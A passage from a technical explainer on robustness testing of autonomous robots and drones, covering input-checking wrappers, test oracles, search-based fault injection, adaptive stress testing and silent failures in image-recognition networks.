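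No program crashed or hung, so the run would have passed under Ballista's simple standard. It would fail an invariant that compares the robot's true speed with the limit, but only if the monitor gets the speed from somewhere else, such as the simulator. A monitor that reads the same NaN and makes the same comparison would not raise an alarm either.

A single NaN can also have a lasting effect. Software often smooths its readings, for example by adding 90% of the old average to 10% of the new reading. Any sum that includes NaN is NaN, so one bad reading spoils every later average, even if the later readings are good.

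Turning the comparison round fixes the immediate problem:

```
if not (speed <= limit):
    slow down
```

Now the robot carries on only if the computer can confirm that the speed is within the limit. NaN fails that test. A reverse speed of −3 still passes, so a full repair also needs the absolute value, and an explicit check that the speed is an ordinary number makes the intention clear:

```
if is_finite(speed) and abs(speed) <= limit:
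    carry on
else:
    stop and report a fault
```

| Speed reading (limit 2 m/s) | Original check | Comparison turned round | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Carries on | Carries on | Carries on |
| 3 | Slows down | Slows down | Stops |
| −3 | Carries on | Carries on | Stops |
| NaN | Carries on | Slows down | Stops |

Zizyte and colleagues found the same kind of fault in several systems, where negative or NaN speed commands broke the limits. They suspected a check written as "not (speed < limit)", but that check catches NaN and lets only negative speeds through, so the NaN failures probably came from a plain comparison like the one above.

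ArduPilot, open-source drone software, exceeded its speed limit without receiving any bad data. It applied the limit to the speed in each direction separately, not to the overall speed. With a limit of 5 metres per second, a drone could move north at 4 and east at 4, giving an overall speed of √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 metres per second.

Many development teams measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. Coverage can't reveal a missing NaN check, because there is no line to run. Koopman's blog post *Mutation Testing* (2016) gives this as a main reason for robustness testing, which often finds bugs caused by missing code.

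### Input-checking wrappers

The usual repair is a wrapper, a short piece of code that checks values before a component uses them. A sanitisation wrapper checks one value at a time and rejects NaN, infinity or anything outside set bounds. A consistency wrapper checks that values agree with each other, for example that an image's stated width and height match the amount of data in it.

The researchers estimated that sanitisation wrappers would have prevented 58 of the ASTAA bugs and consistency wrappers another 40. Together, the wrappers would have prevented 98 of the 112 bugs, or 88%. That figure overstates their effectiveness, because a test tool that injects mostly extreme values will mostly find bugs that a check for extreme values can prevent.

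The accidents in earlier sections involved more ordinary numbers. A sanitisation wrapper would have accepted both Watchkeeper's false laser heights and the time on the Patriot's slow clock, because both were plausible. Catching them would have required a consistency wrapper to compare the laser heights with a GPS height and the Patriot's time with a second clock.

A wrapper also needs a sensible response to a bad value. If it silently replaces a NaN speed with zero, the controller receives a reading for a stationary vehicle and may apply more power, which repeats the original failure. Hutchison and colleagues recommend that components report errors to the rest of the system instead of failing or restarting silently.

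### The test oracle problem

An automatic tool can generate thousands of test runs overnight, but each run needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the robot behaved correctly, and good oracles are hard to find. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem. A person can watch only a few runs, and a crash detector, which can check them all, misses most violations of safety rules. A full specification is better than either, but few of the robots had one.

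The ASTAA team first inferred the missing invariants from manuals and the robot's normal behaviour. If a component usually sends a message every 0.1 seconds and never takes longer than 0.2 seconds, a tester can flag any gap over 0.6 seconds, three times the longest normal gap. In the 2018 data, inferred rules exposed 19 bugs, 11 with simple limits and eight with more complex rules, and the developers fixed most of them. On the ground vehicle with the specification, an estimated timing rule led to the discovery of possible infinite loops.

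Written rules can be wrong, just as inferred ones can. One research robot's documentation required at least five messages a second, while the code and its comments set the rate at one. The testers changed the rule because otherwise every normal run would have failed. That was practical, but it meant treating the code as correct where it conflicted with the documentation.

Katz, Hutchison and colleagues, in *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, tried in 2020 to do without rules. They assumed that unusual runs are more likely to be unsafe. First they ran a simulated robot many times with normal inputs and recorded low-level details, such as how much memory its programs used or how many instructions they executed. An algorithm then sorted similar runs into clusters. For each new run they calculated

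score = distance to the cluster's centre / average distance of the cluster's own runs,

and took the lowest score across all clusters. A score above 1 counted as an anomaly. If a cluster's runs lie 4 units from its centre on average, a new run 10 units away scores 2.5 and raises an alarm. In a looser cluster with an average of 20, the same distance scores only 0.5.

They tested the method on one component of BenchMark Bot, a research robot, and on Fetch, a commercial warehouse robot, and compared the alarms with hand-written safety invariants:

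| What the tool recorded | BenchMark Bot: violations detected | BenchMark Bot: alarms that were false | Fetch: violations detected | Fetch: alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time and memory use | 44% | 0% | 11% | 50% |
| Memory errors | 66% | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| Counts of low-level operations | 100% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Crashes only, for comparison | 44% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

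The best version detected half of the violations on Fetch, eight times as many as a crash detector. For every 100 unsafe runs, it would raise about 67 alarms, 17 of them false. A tester with no specification would probably take the time to check 17 harmless runs in order to find 44 unsafe ones that a crash detector would miss.

Some of the detections counted as false alarms were real faults. On BenchMark Bot, the memory-error version flagged runs in which a bad map value could corrupt memory without causing a crash. The invariants had no rule against this, so the comparison scored these correct detections as false alarms.

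The method can miss failures caused by bad values in messages, because the tools recorded how the program ran but not the values it handled. A robot that obeys a command to drive at 9 metres a second may execute almost the same instructions as one that drives at 2, so the recording can look normal even when the robot exceeds its speed limit.

### RIOT: from an internal bug to an outside trigger

The developers who dismissed the arm fault were wrong, but it was reasonable to ask whether a bad value injected deep inside the software would ever occur there in practice. ASTAA's successor, Robustness Inside Out Testing (RIOT), tries to answer that question by working outwards from the fault. As Katz, Zizyte and colleagues described it in a 2020 paper of the same name, the tool makes one component fail, works out a general rule for the inputs that cause the failure, finds which outside inputs affect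 those values, and then searches for outside inputs that satisfy the rule.

The example was Husky, a small autonomous rover. Its navigation component crashed if the product of two numbers in a map message was negative or very large. The destination a user gave the rover affected those numbers, and the search found that any destination in a narrow strip at the lower edge of the map caused the crash. A dictionary of exceptional values would have missed this because the destinations were ordinary coordinates. Each random try had about a 1 in 26,000 chance of hitting the strip, so random testing would have needed about 60,000 tries for a 90% chance of hitting it at least once.

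The researchers changed the rover's software to use that kind of map message, which it normally ignores, so Husky's owners were never at risk from this crash. The example still demonstrates the method on a realistic program.

### What has become of the method

Intercepting messages is now a common way to test robots in the laboratory. Much of the work uses ROS, the Robot Operating System, an open-source framework through which robot components exchange messages. *Scenario Execution for Robotics* (2024) describes a test library that adds noise to laser scans or drops part of them, and shows that a robot's estimate of its position gets worse as the faults increase. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) uses a similar component to corrupt, delay or withhold sensor messages when testing an AI assistant that diagnoses robot errors. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* injects faults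 at a higher level, into mission commands. The faults occur near checkpoints and the edges of restricted zones, where a wrong command soon becomes impossible to correct.

Other testers alter the program instead of its messages to find out how good their tests are. *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers made 1,260 small changes to one ROS package. The tests detected about 41% of them. Some of the changes may have been harmless, but a team with tests like these should not treat passing them as proof that its robot works.

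Judging the results is still the hard part of testing. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers on robot testing and counted 43 about simulation but only five about test activities, from planning a test to evaluating its outcome. A newer idea, used in *VISOR* (2026), is to have an AI model that understands images decide whether a robot behaved correctly.

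*RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) collects 33 real defects in a ROS navigation system, 17 of which are failures to validate input, the weakness that ASTAA kept finding. Three leading AI models repaired the defects successfully in 66.7% of attempts when a repair only had to keep the program running, but in 22.2% when the simulated robot also had to behave correctly. The stricter oracle (the test for a successful repair) may explain the gap, but the two groups contain different defects, and the second may simply be harder to repair.

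Tuzikov then wrote 11 counterfeit repairs that hid the symptom but left the defect in place, and the benchmark's oracle accepted all of them. A stricter statistical comparison with correctly repaired robots rejected four of the 11 and none of five genuine repairs. A looser threshold for rejection caught seven but also rejected one genuine repair. In the recorded data, the robot behaviour produced by the remaining four was indistinguishable from that produced by genuine repairs, so a tester would have to record more of what happens inside the software to catch them.

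*RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) injected two faults into a simulated robot's navigation software. Weakening the steering alone made the robot fail 6 of 21 test missions. Removing a cap that helped the robot slow down in turns caused no failures on its own, because a robot that steers properly turns quickly enough without the cap. The two faults together caused 16 failures. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, corrected the steering but did not restore the cap, and the repaired robot still passed every mission.

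Across 50 tasks with two injected faults each, the model produced 49 repairs that passed all the hidden tests, but only 17 of them removed both faults. Some of these misses are excusable, because in 18 of the other 32 cases the remaining fault was a setting whose correct value the documentation did not state. The instructions also asked for minimal repairs. Without that request, the model removed both faults in 24 of the 50 tasks.

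Dan calls the missing cap a "quiet fault". A robot without the cap can pass its missions while its steering works, but will swing wide when the steering weakens. Injecting one fault at a time into the repaired robot would expose the missing cap if the tester weakens the steering and compares the result with a robot that still has its cap.

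## Searching automatically for the faults that do most damage

A single bad message triggered most of the bugs that ASTAA found, so a tool that injected dictionary values at random times had a fair chance of finding them. Other failures occur only with a particular type of fault that has a particular size, start time and duration. Random injection rarely gets all four right in one run. Search-based fault injection uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next fault.

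An invented example shows the odds. Suppose a driverless truck leaves the road only if its reported position drifts sideways. The drift rate has to fall within one tenth of the range under test, the drift has to start in one 10-second stretch of a 200-second run, and its duration has to fall within one tenth of its range too. If the tester chooses among three kinds of fault, a random run causes the failure with probability

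1/3 × 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/6,000.

On average the tester needs 6,000 runs, or two weeks of simulated driving, to see the failure once.

A search treats testing as an optimisation problem. The tester defines a severity score S that rises as the vehicle gets closer to failing, and the search looks for the scenario *x* and the fault *f* that maximise S(*x*, *f*). A drift that pushes the truck half a metre towards the verge scores higher than one that has no effect, so the search tries similar drifts next. This works only if near misses raise the score. A speed reading, for example, is either NaN or it isn't, so a search for the NaN fault in the previous section would have no near misses to guide it and would do no better than random injection.

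### Choosing the moment by hand

An earlier way to find dangerous faults more often was to work out in advance when a fault would be dangerous. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) did this for openpilot, a program that controls the speed and steering of some ordinary cars. Openpilot had 22,000 lines of code, and a fault could occur at far too many places and moments to test them all.

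They listed the situations in which a wrong command could cause an accident. For speed control, two numbers defined the situation: the headway time, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the car's own speed, and the difference between the two cars' speeds. One of the resulting rules was roughly:

```
if headway_time < safe_headway and own_speed > lead_speed:
    inject the fault
```

The safe headway was two to three seconds. Checkers then watched for three hazards: getting too close to the car ahead, stopping with nothing in front, and leaving the lane.

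Guided injection covered more of the hazards than random injection did. But its rules stay fixed, so a near miss in one run doesn't improve the next. It also never injects a fault in a situation the analyst didn't list.

### A genetic algorithm and an Army convoy

In 2026, Hickey and Vlahopoulos, in *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, searched for faults that would defeat the Robotics Technology Kernel (RTK), the US Army's software for driving uncrewed ground vehicles. In their simulated convoy, a leader drove along a set path and a follower running RTK had to keep up with it. The test tool intercepted the follower's GPS data, much as ASTAA intercepts messages, and applied three kinds of fault. Let *p*(*t*) be the correct position at time *t* and *t*₀ the moment the fault starts:

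| Fault | Position that reaches the software |
|---|---|
| Loss | None, because the tool blocks the messages |
| Constant offset | *p*(*t*) + *b* |
| Slow drift | *p*(*t*) + *r* × (*t* − *t*₀) |

A genetic algorithm chose the start time, duration and size. This kind of search imitates breeding:

```
create a first generation of random test cases
repeat for each generation:
    run every case in the simulator and score it
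    keep the cases with the best scores
    mix their settings and change a few at random
    use the results as the next generation
```

Hickey, Vlahopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of Unsupervised Testing for Software Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, had set out the method in more detail. They built the interception and the automatic running of tests into Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, but tried the search itself on a much smaller simulator called TankSim. The algorithm set 23 values in each case, including the vehicle's start and target, the position of an obstacle, and which messages to drop or alter. It ran 20 cases in each of 15 generations, or 300 runs in all, and pursued three objectives at once:

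- Severity: 1.0 for a software crash, 0.9 for a collision, 0.8 for a vehicle that stops moving, 0.6 for a timeout and 0 for reaching the target.
- Fault diversity: (1 − √|*c*/*t* − 0.25|)¹⁰, where *t* is the number of failures in the generation and *c* is the number of the same type as this one.
- Input diversity: the average of √Σ((*x*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)/*m*ⱼ)² over all other cases so far, where *x*ⱼ and *y*ⱼ are the two cases' values for setting *j* and *m*ⱼ is its upper limit.

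The fault-diversity score falls sharply when one type of failure becomes too common. If 5 of 20 failures are collisions, each collision scores 1. With 6 collisions, each scores 0.08, and with 10, each scores 0.001. The first generation was random, and many of its vehicles reached their target despite the altered data. In the last generation none did, and the failures were spread fairly evenly across the four types.

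The severity scale gives a software crash the top score, though a crash that stops the vehicle may be the safest outcome on the list. A vehicle that reaches its target scores zero however badly it drove, so the scores don't direct the search toward faults that nearly ruin the mission. Users can change the scores, but with any fixed score for "reached target", good and bad runs that reach the target will still score the same.

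### Why the fault-free run matters

The RTK experiment dealt with this by running each mission without a fault as well, and measuring how much worse the faulty run was. A simple score of this kind is

S = Σ *w*ᵢ × (*m*ᵢ with the fault − *m*ᵢ without it),

where each *m*ᵢ is a measurement such as distance from the path, excess speed or jerkiness, and *w*ᵢ is its weight.

Suppose the follower normally strays at most 0.4 metres from its path, but with a fault it strays 1.9 metres and still arrives. A test oracle that checks only for arrival would pass both runs. Comparing the deviations reveals the extra 1.5 metres, and the search then tries similar faults, one of which may push the vehicle off the road.

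The subtraction also prevents the search from raising the score just by picking difficult routes. The algorithm chooses the scenario as well as the fault, and on a winding path the follower might stray 1.7 metres even with perfect data. If the score counted only the distance from the path, such a route could score highly even when the fault had little effect, and the tester would learn little about faults.

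Comparing a faulty run with a fault-free one takes little effort, but it misses any defect present in both. The ArduPilot drone that broke its speed limit without any bad data would have scored zero for that violation, so testers still need to check safety invariants.

### What a small position error did

The RTK search produced several kinds of failure: a large gap in the convoy, a timeout, a follower that left the path, and a mission completed with degraded performance. Hickey and Vlahopoulos report that the search found many more failure conditions than random injection. In the final generation, an offset of 1.1 metres combined with a drift of 0.1 metres a second was enough to cause failure.

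The drift probably did much of the harm. If both errors point the same way, the total error after *t* seconds is 1.1 + 0.1*t* metres. After half a minute it reaches 4.1 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane. But if the receiver reports ten times a second, the drift adds only one centimetre per message, so checks for sudden jumps or impossible values would miss it. Like Watchkeeper's false heights, it would show up only in a comparison with another sensor.

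Faults smaller than 1.1 metres may also cause failure, because the algorithm searched for severe and varied failures, not for the smallest harmful fault. To find that fault, a tester could maximise S − *k* × (size of the fault), where *k* sets the penalty for larger faults.

### Adaptive stress testing: the most likely way to fail

A search for damage alone can return useless answers. An oncoming car that swerves into the test vehicle's lane at the last moment causes a crash that no software could prevent. Adaptive stress testing looks instead for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, state the objective as:

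maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ), provided that the run ends in failure.

Here *x* is a disturbance at one time step, such as a gust or a pilot's turn, and *p*(*x* | *s*) is its probability density given the state *s* of the simulation. A sequence of three moderately unlikely disturbances can be more likely than a sequence of two ordinary ones and one extraordinary one. Using probabilities instead of densities for simplicity, the first sequence might have probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is four times the second's 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.00025.

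A learning program plays the part of the environment and collects a reward:

```
at every step:              add log p(disturbance)
at the end, after failure:  add a fixed reward
at the end, otherwise:      subtract the closest distance to failure
```

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The last line guides the program's search because it penalises a miss by 200 metres less than a miss by 2,000.

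Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The software was a compiled program whose internal state the testers couldn't see, so they controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight. Their tree search starts each run by following the seeds that have earned the best rewards so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. It then adds a new seed, finishes the flight at random, and updates its reward estimate for every choice along the way.

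A failure meant a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none. The encounters began with aircraft likely to collide, and the search then chose unhelpful manoeuvres for the pilots, so these figures are not failure rates.

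In one failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to an instruction to climb. The instruction was sensible when the system gave it, but by the time the pilot obeyed, the pilot's aircraft was below the other one and climbing towards it. The cause was a delay, as at Dhahran, not a wrong measurement.

The three-aircraft tests exposed a different weakness. ACAS X units exchange messages in pairs to coordinate which aircraft climbs and which descends. In rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and the system instructed them all to hold the same climb rate, which kept them at the same height as they converged. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

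Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side with the same seeds and rewarded the search when only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions and 27,000 recorded flights, they found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X. With the roles reversed, they found 39 that happened only with TCAS. This comparison is especially useful after a software upgrade, when average performance can improve while some situations get worse. ACAS X gives fewer unnecessary alerts partly because it alerts later, and in some fast climbs and descents the later alert left pilots too little time.

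### Searching for the edge

A test range can afford only a few live tests of an autonomous vehicle, and neither an easy mission nor a hopeless one teaches much. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory therefore built a tool that looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, describe the search, which works roughly like this:

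```
run a few scenarios
repeat until the time runs out:
    fit a model that predicts the result of every scenario
        and how uncertain each prediction is
    score each scenario by its predicted slope and its uncertainty
    run the scenario with the highest score
```

The search uses the slope to find places where the result changes fast, and the uncertainty to find places it has not yet explored. Two settings control the balance between them. The tool then groups the results and picks out neighbouring scenarios that ended differently.

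Their example was a simulated undersea vehicle that had to reach a goal and return to a recovery point before its battery ran out. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, could move east or north, so the search had six numbers to vary. The vehicle turned back if it estimated that its charge was too low to finish. The tool scored the goal and the return separately, so it could distinguish a vehicle that abandoned the goal and returned from one that ran out of power on the way. The boundary between those two results is the useful one for a tester who wants to know where safe failure ends.

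The team measured accuracy on mathematical functions with known boundaries. On a function with sharp steps, the search covered nearly the whole boundary with less than half as many samples as an even spread needed. A sorting method tested on 5,000 evenly spread samples of that function found 88% of the samples near a boundary and made no false identifications. On a more irregular function, only half of the samples it identified were near a boundary. Adding a third input greatly increased the number of runs, so a simulation with 23 inputs, such as TankSim, could need many more.

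| Search | What it favours | Where it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Severe and varied failures | Faults that an enemy may choose |
| Adaptive stress testing | Probable failures | Accidents, noise and human delay |
| Boundary search | Sudden changes in the result | Planning a few live tests |

### When one drone's error makes another crash

In a swarm, each drone steers partly by the positions its neighbours report, so a fault in one drone can damage another. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) gave one simulated drone a false position and looked for crashes among the others. In one example, a neighbour moved to keep the formation together and hit an obstacle it would otherwise have avoided. The drone with the false position flew on undamaged, which would make the cause of the crash hard to find.

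Whether the neighbour hit the obstacle depended on timing. If the false position lasted too briefly, the neighbour passed the obstacle on one side, and if it lasted too long, on the other. The search looked for the drones and timing that brought the neighbour closest to the obstacle. It found a weakness in 49% of missions with five drones, against 8% for random testing. The rate fell to 5% when it searched only for the timing and picked the drones at random, and to 12% when it searched only for the drones and picked the timing at random.

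Other recent swarm research relies on random faults. *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (2026) injects them into a group of eight drones, with 100 runs per configuration. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) removes between 10% and 75% of a swarm at random, and also tests cascades and the loss of a whole region. Random tests are a good way to estimate how a swarm copes on average, but they provide little information about the worst single fault.

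### Do simulated failures occur in the field?

All the searches above ran in simulators, which have bugs of their own. Hickey and Vlahopoulos note that their drift failures resemble behaviour observed in tests with GPS position errors. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than repeating the same case on a real vehicle.

Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues did repeat their cases in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026). They tested Drone Response, a search-and-rescue drone system, by injecting mode changes at different moments in simulated flights. Their tool varied the conditions within set limits rather than optimising a score, but the same question about the simulator applies. In one failure, the drone ignored a person who tried to take control during take-off. This happened in all 20 runs when the command came within the first second, in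 65% of runs when it came between one and five seconds, and never when it came later. The drone took off in a mode that did not accept the command, then switched to one that did.

They recreated six of the simulated failures with a real six-rotor drone, and four occurred again. In one, the drone switched back and forth between landing and flying its mission, and the test pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The other two failures involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross, which the simulator evidently modelled badly.

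Because the sample is so small, four out of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 22% and 96%. The team also left out a failure caused by GPS noise because they could not control the satellite signals outdoors, so their result is not direct evidence for the position faults in the RTK convoy.

Afzal's *Quality Assurance Automation in Autonomous Systems* reports that most of the robot bugs in an earlier study could be reproduced even in a crude simulator. That is a good reason to use one, but it doesn't show that most failures found in a simulator are real, since the simulator may add many of its own.

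### How likely are they, and how many are there?

The genetic algorithm does not estimate how often the faults it finds will occur. Adaptive stress testing ranks failures by likelihood, but the ranking depends on the accuracy of the underlying model. Lee and colleagues judged some sudden manoeuvres to be even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots receive an early traffic warning that the simulator left out. The likelihood values are also probability densities, not failure rates.

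Ruling out unlikely faults can be a mistake when testing a weapon. A drift of 0.1 metres a second in one particular half-minute may be very unlikely as an accident, but an enemy who can falsify GPS signals may produce it on purpose. Yao and colleagues point out that most defences for single drones ignore position errors below ten metres, because ordinary GPS errors can be that large. The RTK follower failed with a starting offset about a ninth of that.

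Counts of failures can also overstate the number of faults. Chambers and colleagues ran 11,160 simulated flights, of which 77 failed. Grouping similar runs reduced these to 11 cases, three of which were mistakes in the test oracle. The system's lead software architect helped to confirm the other eight as faults, but the two involving the geofence did not recur on the real drone and may exist only in the simulator. The 77 failures therefore represent six to eight faults. That is still a strong result, since the developers had found only one of the eight in 18 months of simulation and flying.

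Searches that reward variety can also find many failures with the same cause. The fault-diversity formula balances the types of outcome, so a timeout and a collision count as different even if one missing check caused both. The 28 near-collisions specific to ACAS X came from only ten starting positions. Yao and colleagues found an average of five weaknesses per mission in one control algorithm, but all of them ended with a drone hitting an obstacle. A single design choice, to value formation above avoiding obstacles, may explain most of them. Testers can check for a shared cause by repairing one cause and rerunning every failing case, since those that still fail have another cause.

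If a search finds no weaknesses, that is poor evidence that none exist. The first tool that Yao and colleagues built found no weaknesses in a second control algorithm, and by its own rules would have reported every mission as resilient. Their improved tool found weaknesses in 61% to 100% of missions using the same algorithm, depending on the size of the swarm and of the position error.

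## Image recognition networks that give wrong answers without an error message

A system can check a position or speed in a message against a limit or a second sensor, but it has much less to check in the output of an image recognition network. The network takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "truck", with a score. A wrong label has the same format as a right one, arrives just as quickly and may have just as high a score.

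### Why a network always returns a label

A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. A network that sorts pictures into three classes ends with three raw scores. A formula called softmax turns them into shares that add up to 100%:

share of class *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ) / (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + e^(*z*₃)),

where *z* is a raw score and e is about 2.718.

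Suppose a drone's network has three classes: missile launcher, truck and tank. The drone flies over a combine harvester, which wasn't in any of the training pictures. The harvester's long unloading pipe looks a little like a launch tube.

| Class | Raw score *z* | e^*z* | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher | 4.0 | 54.60 | 92.6% |
| Truck | 1.0 | 2.72 | 4.6% |
| Tank | 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.8% |

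The table has no row for "none of these", so the shares of the three classes always add up to 100%. The shares also depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of 14, 11 and 10.5 would give the same 92.6%, although they might come from a much clearer picture. Designers can add a fourth class called "other", but they have to train it on examples, and nobody can collect examples of everything else.

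When an image recognition network gives a wrong answer, no program has crashed and no part has broken, so a monitor that looks for crashes misses the error. Such failures are typical of robots in general. *HALO* (2025), which describes the safety software of an autonomous racing car, found that wrong or late data were much more common than stalled or crashed programs.

### Unfamiliar and damaged input

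A network can do badly on radar images of targets it was trained to recognise. Synthetic aperture radar, carried by an aircraft or satellite, combines many echoes into a picture of the ground. Real images of enemy vehicles are scarce, so Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues at the US Navy and Air Force trained 50 networks on simulated ones in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025). They then tested the networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, on real radar images from a well-known 1990s collection.

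| Test images | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with added noise as in training | 88% | 94% | 97% |
| Real, radar 14 to 17 degrees above the horizon | 70% | 79% | 87% |
| Real, radar about 30 degrees above the horizon | 11% | 54% | 96% |

The last row covers only 114 images of two vehicle types, so the averages are rough. But networks that scored within ten points of each other on familiar images ranged from nearly useless to nearly perfect when the radar was pointed down more steeply. An army that tested one of them only on familiar images would have had little idea how well it worked at the steeper angle.

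In a new theatre of war, the viewing angle, background and vehicles can all change at once. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists new target types, unfamiliar sensors and electronic jamming among the conditions that image recognition networks still have to handle.

The sensor itself can also change. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) catalogues faults in cameras, radars and lidars (which measure distance with laser light), including false colours, a slightly misaligned radar antenna, and measurements that drift as the sensor warms up. A sensor can keep sending data despite any of these faults. In *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026), a detection network on a small onboard computer kept 89% of its detections on average under injected faults, but only about 70% in the worst case.

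The effect of dropped camera frames depends on the task. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports results from a rig in which a real onboard computer drives a simulated car. The car overtook successfully in 97% of runs when the rig dropped 1% of the frames, but in only 55% when it dropped 10%. Success at following another car, a much easier task, fell only from nearly 100% to 94%.

### Corrupted computation

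The second source of wrong labels is a computer error during the processing of a familiar picture. Radiation, heat or a weak component can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Many networks store each weight as 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the size (the exponent) and 23 for the remaining digits.

| Weight before | Bit that flips | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Last digit | 0.50000006 |
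| 0.5 | Sign | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 2.0 | Highest exponent bit | 0 |

The last two rows illustrate the point in *TreeFI* (2026) that the effect of a flip depends strongly on the value it corrupts. If a weight of 10³⁸ feeds into the raw score for "launcher", softmax can give that class a probability of 100% for almost any picture.

*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of this kind, observed through the network's outputs. The researchers put a small computer board in a proton beam while a network on it repeatedly labelled ten pictures of things such as dogs, ships and trucks, in blocks of 100 labels. In one block, the first 61 labels were right and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the pictures showed a bird.

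| Check | Result during that block |
|---|---|
| Is the program running? | Yes, with no error |
| Time between labels | Normal, 23 to 24 milliseconds |
| Operating system's log | No related message |
| Test of 0.5% of the memory, before the block | Passed |
| Power supply | Normal |
| Comparison with the right answers | 39 wrong in a row |

The researchers added the last check for the experiment. It relied on a list of right answers, which a drone over enemy territory would not have. Nobody knows which part failed, but the wrong labels continued for about 0.9 seconds and stopped only because the test reloaded the chip at the end of every block.

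Over the whole experiment, the team counted seven interruptions that needed at least a restart and two silent corruptions. The silent corruptions may be undercounted because the labels from 30 of the 92 blocks were lost, nearly all of them at the beam energies where the silent corruptions occurred. The beam was far stronger than natural radiation, so the counts don't measure how often these failures would happen in service.

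Test pictures with known labels would have caught the "bird" failure. If one picture in every 20 is a test picture, a stuck label shows up within about half a second, and the tests use 5% of the network's capacity. The test pictures have to come from at least two classes, or a network stuck on "bird" might pass. *ESupNNet* (2026) instead adds a supervising network to detect errors caused by corrupted weights.

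Earlier work was more reassuring about perception. Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *VAP*, flipped bits in open-source driving software and measured how often the final output changed. Flipping bits in two of the last steps before the steering and brakes changed it in 71% and 80% of cases, while errors in the steps that process sensor data changed it much less often. Yuan and Kurdahi also report that, on embedded hardware, faults in perception do the least harm and faults in control the most. Perception tolerates faults better because an image contains far more information than the network needs, and the result from the next image soon replaces a bad one.

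These findings are compatible with the stuck label because the test conditions differed. Wan and colleagues injected errors that lasted one computing cycle and assumed that error-correcting codes protected the memory, but the main memory on Memon's board had no such codes. A transient bit flip in the processor affects the result for one image at most, whereas a flip in a stored weight can cause wrong results for every image until someone reloads the network.

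Tests that flip one bit at a time may also be unrealistic. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million hours of simulation to study faults in a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most networks. Single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting bit-flip errors.

An update can also introduce corrupted data. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which a ship downloads new data for a weapon over a poor connection. The download is interrupted several times, the checksums that should reveal the damage are lost, and the crew believes it has a good copy.

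### One wrong label on its way to a decision

The harvester's label then goes to a tracker, which follows the object from frame to frame and combines the labels because any one frame may be blurred. A common method multiplies each class's shares across frames and rescales the results to total 100%, which is equivalent to adding the raw scores.

| Frames combined | Launcher | Truck | Tank | Share for "launcher" |
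|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 92.6% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 1.5 | 99.98% |

Multiplying the results from each frame assumes that every frame is independent evidence, but three frames of a harvester from the same angle provide hardly more evidence that it is a launcher than one frame does.

When errors really are independent, combining frames works very well. If glare or noise makes the label wrong in a random 10% of frames, a majority vote over five frames is wrong with probability

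10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or less than 1%. If the label is wrong because of the object's shape, all five frames are wrong together and the vote changes nothing.

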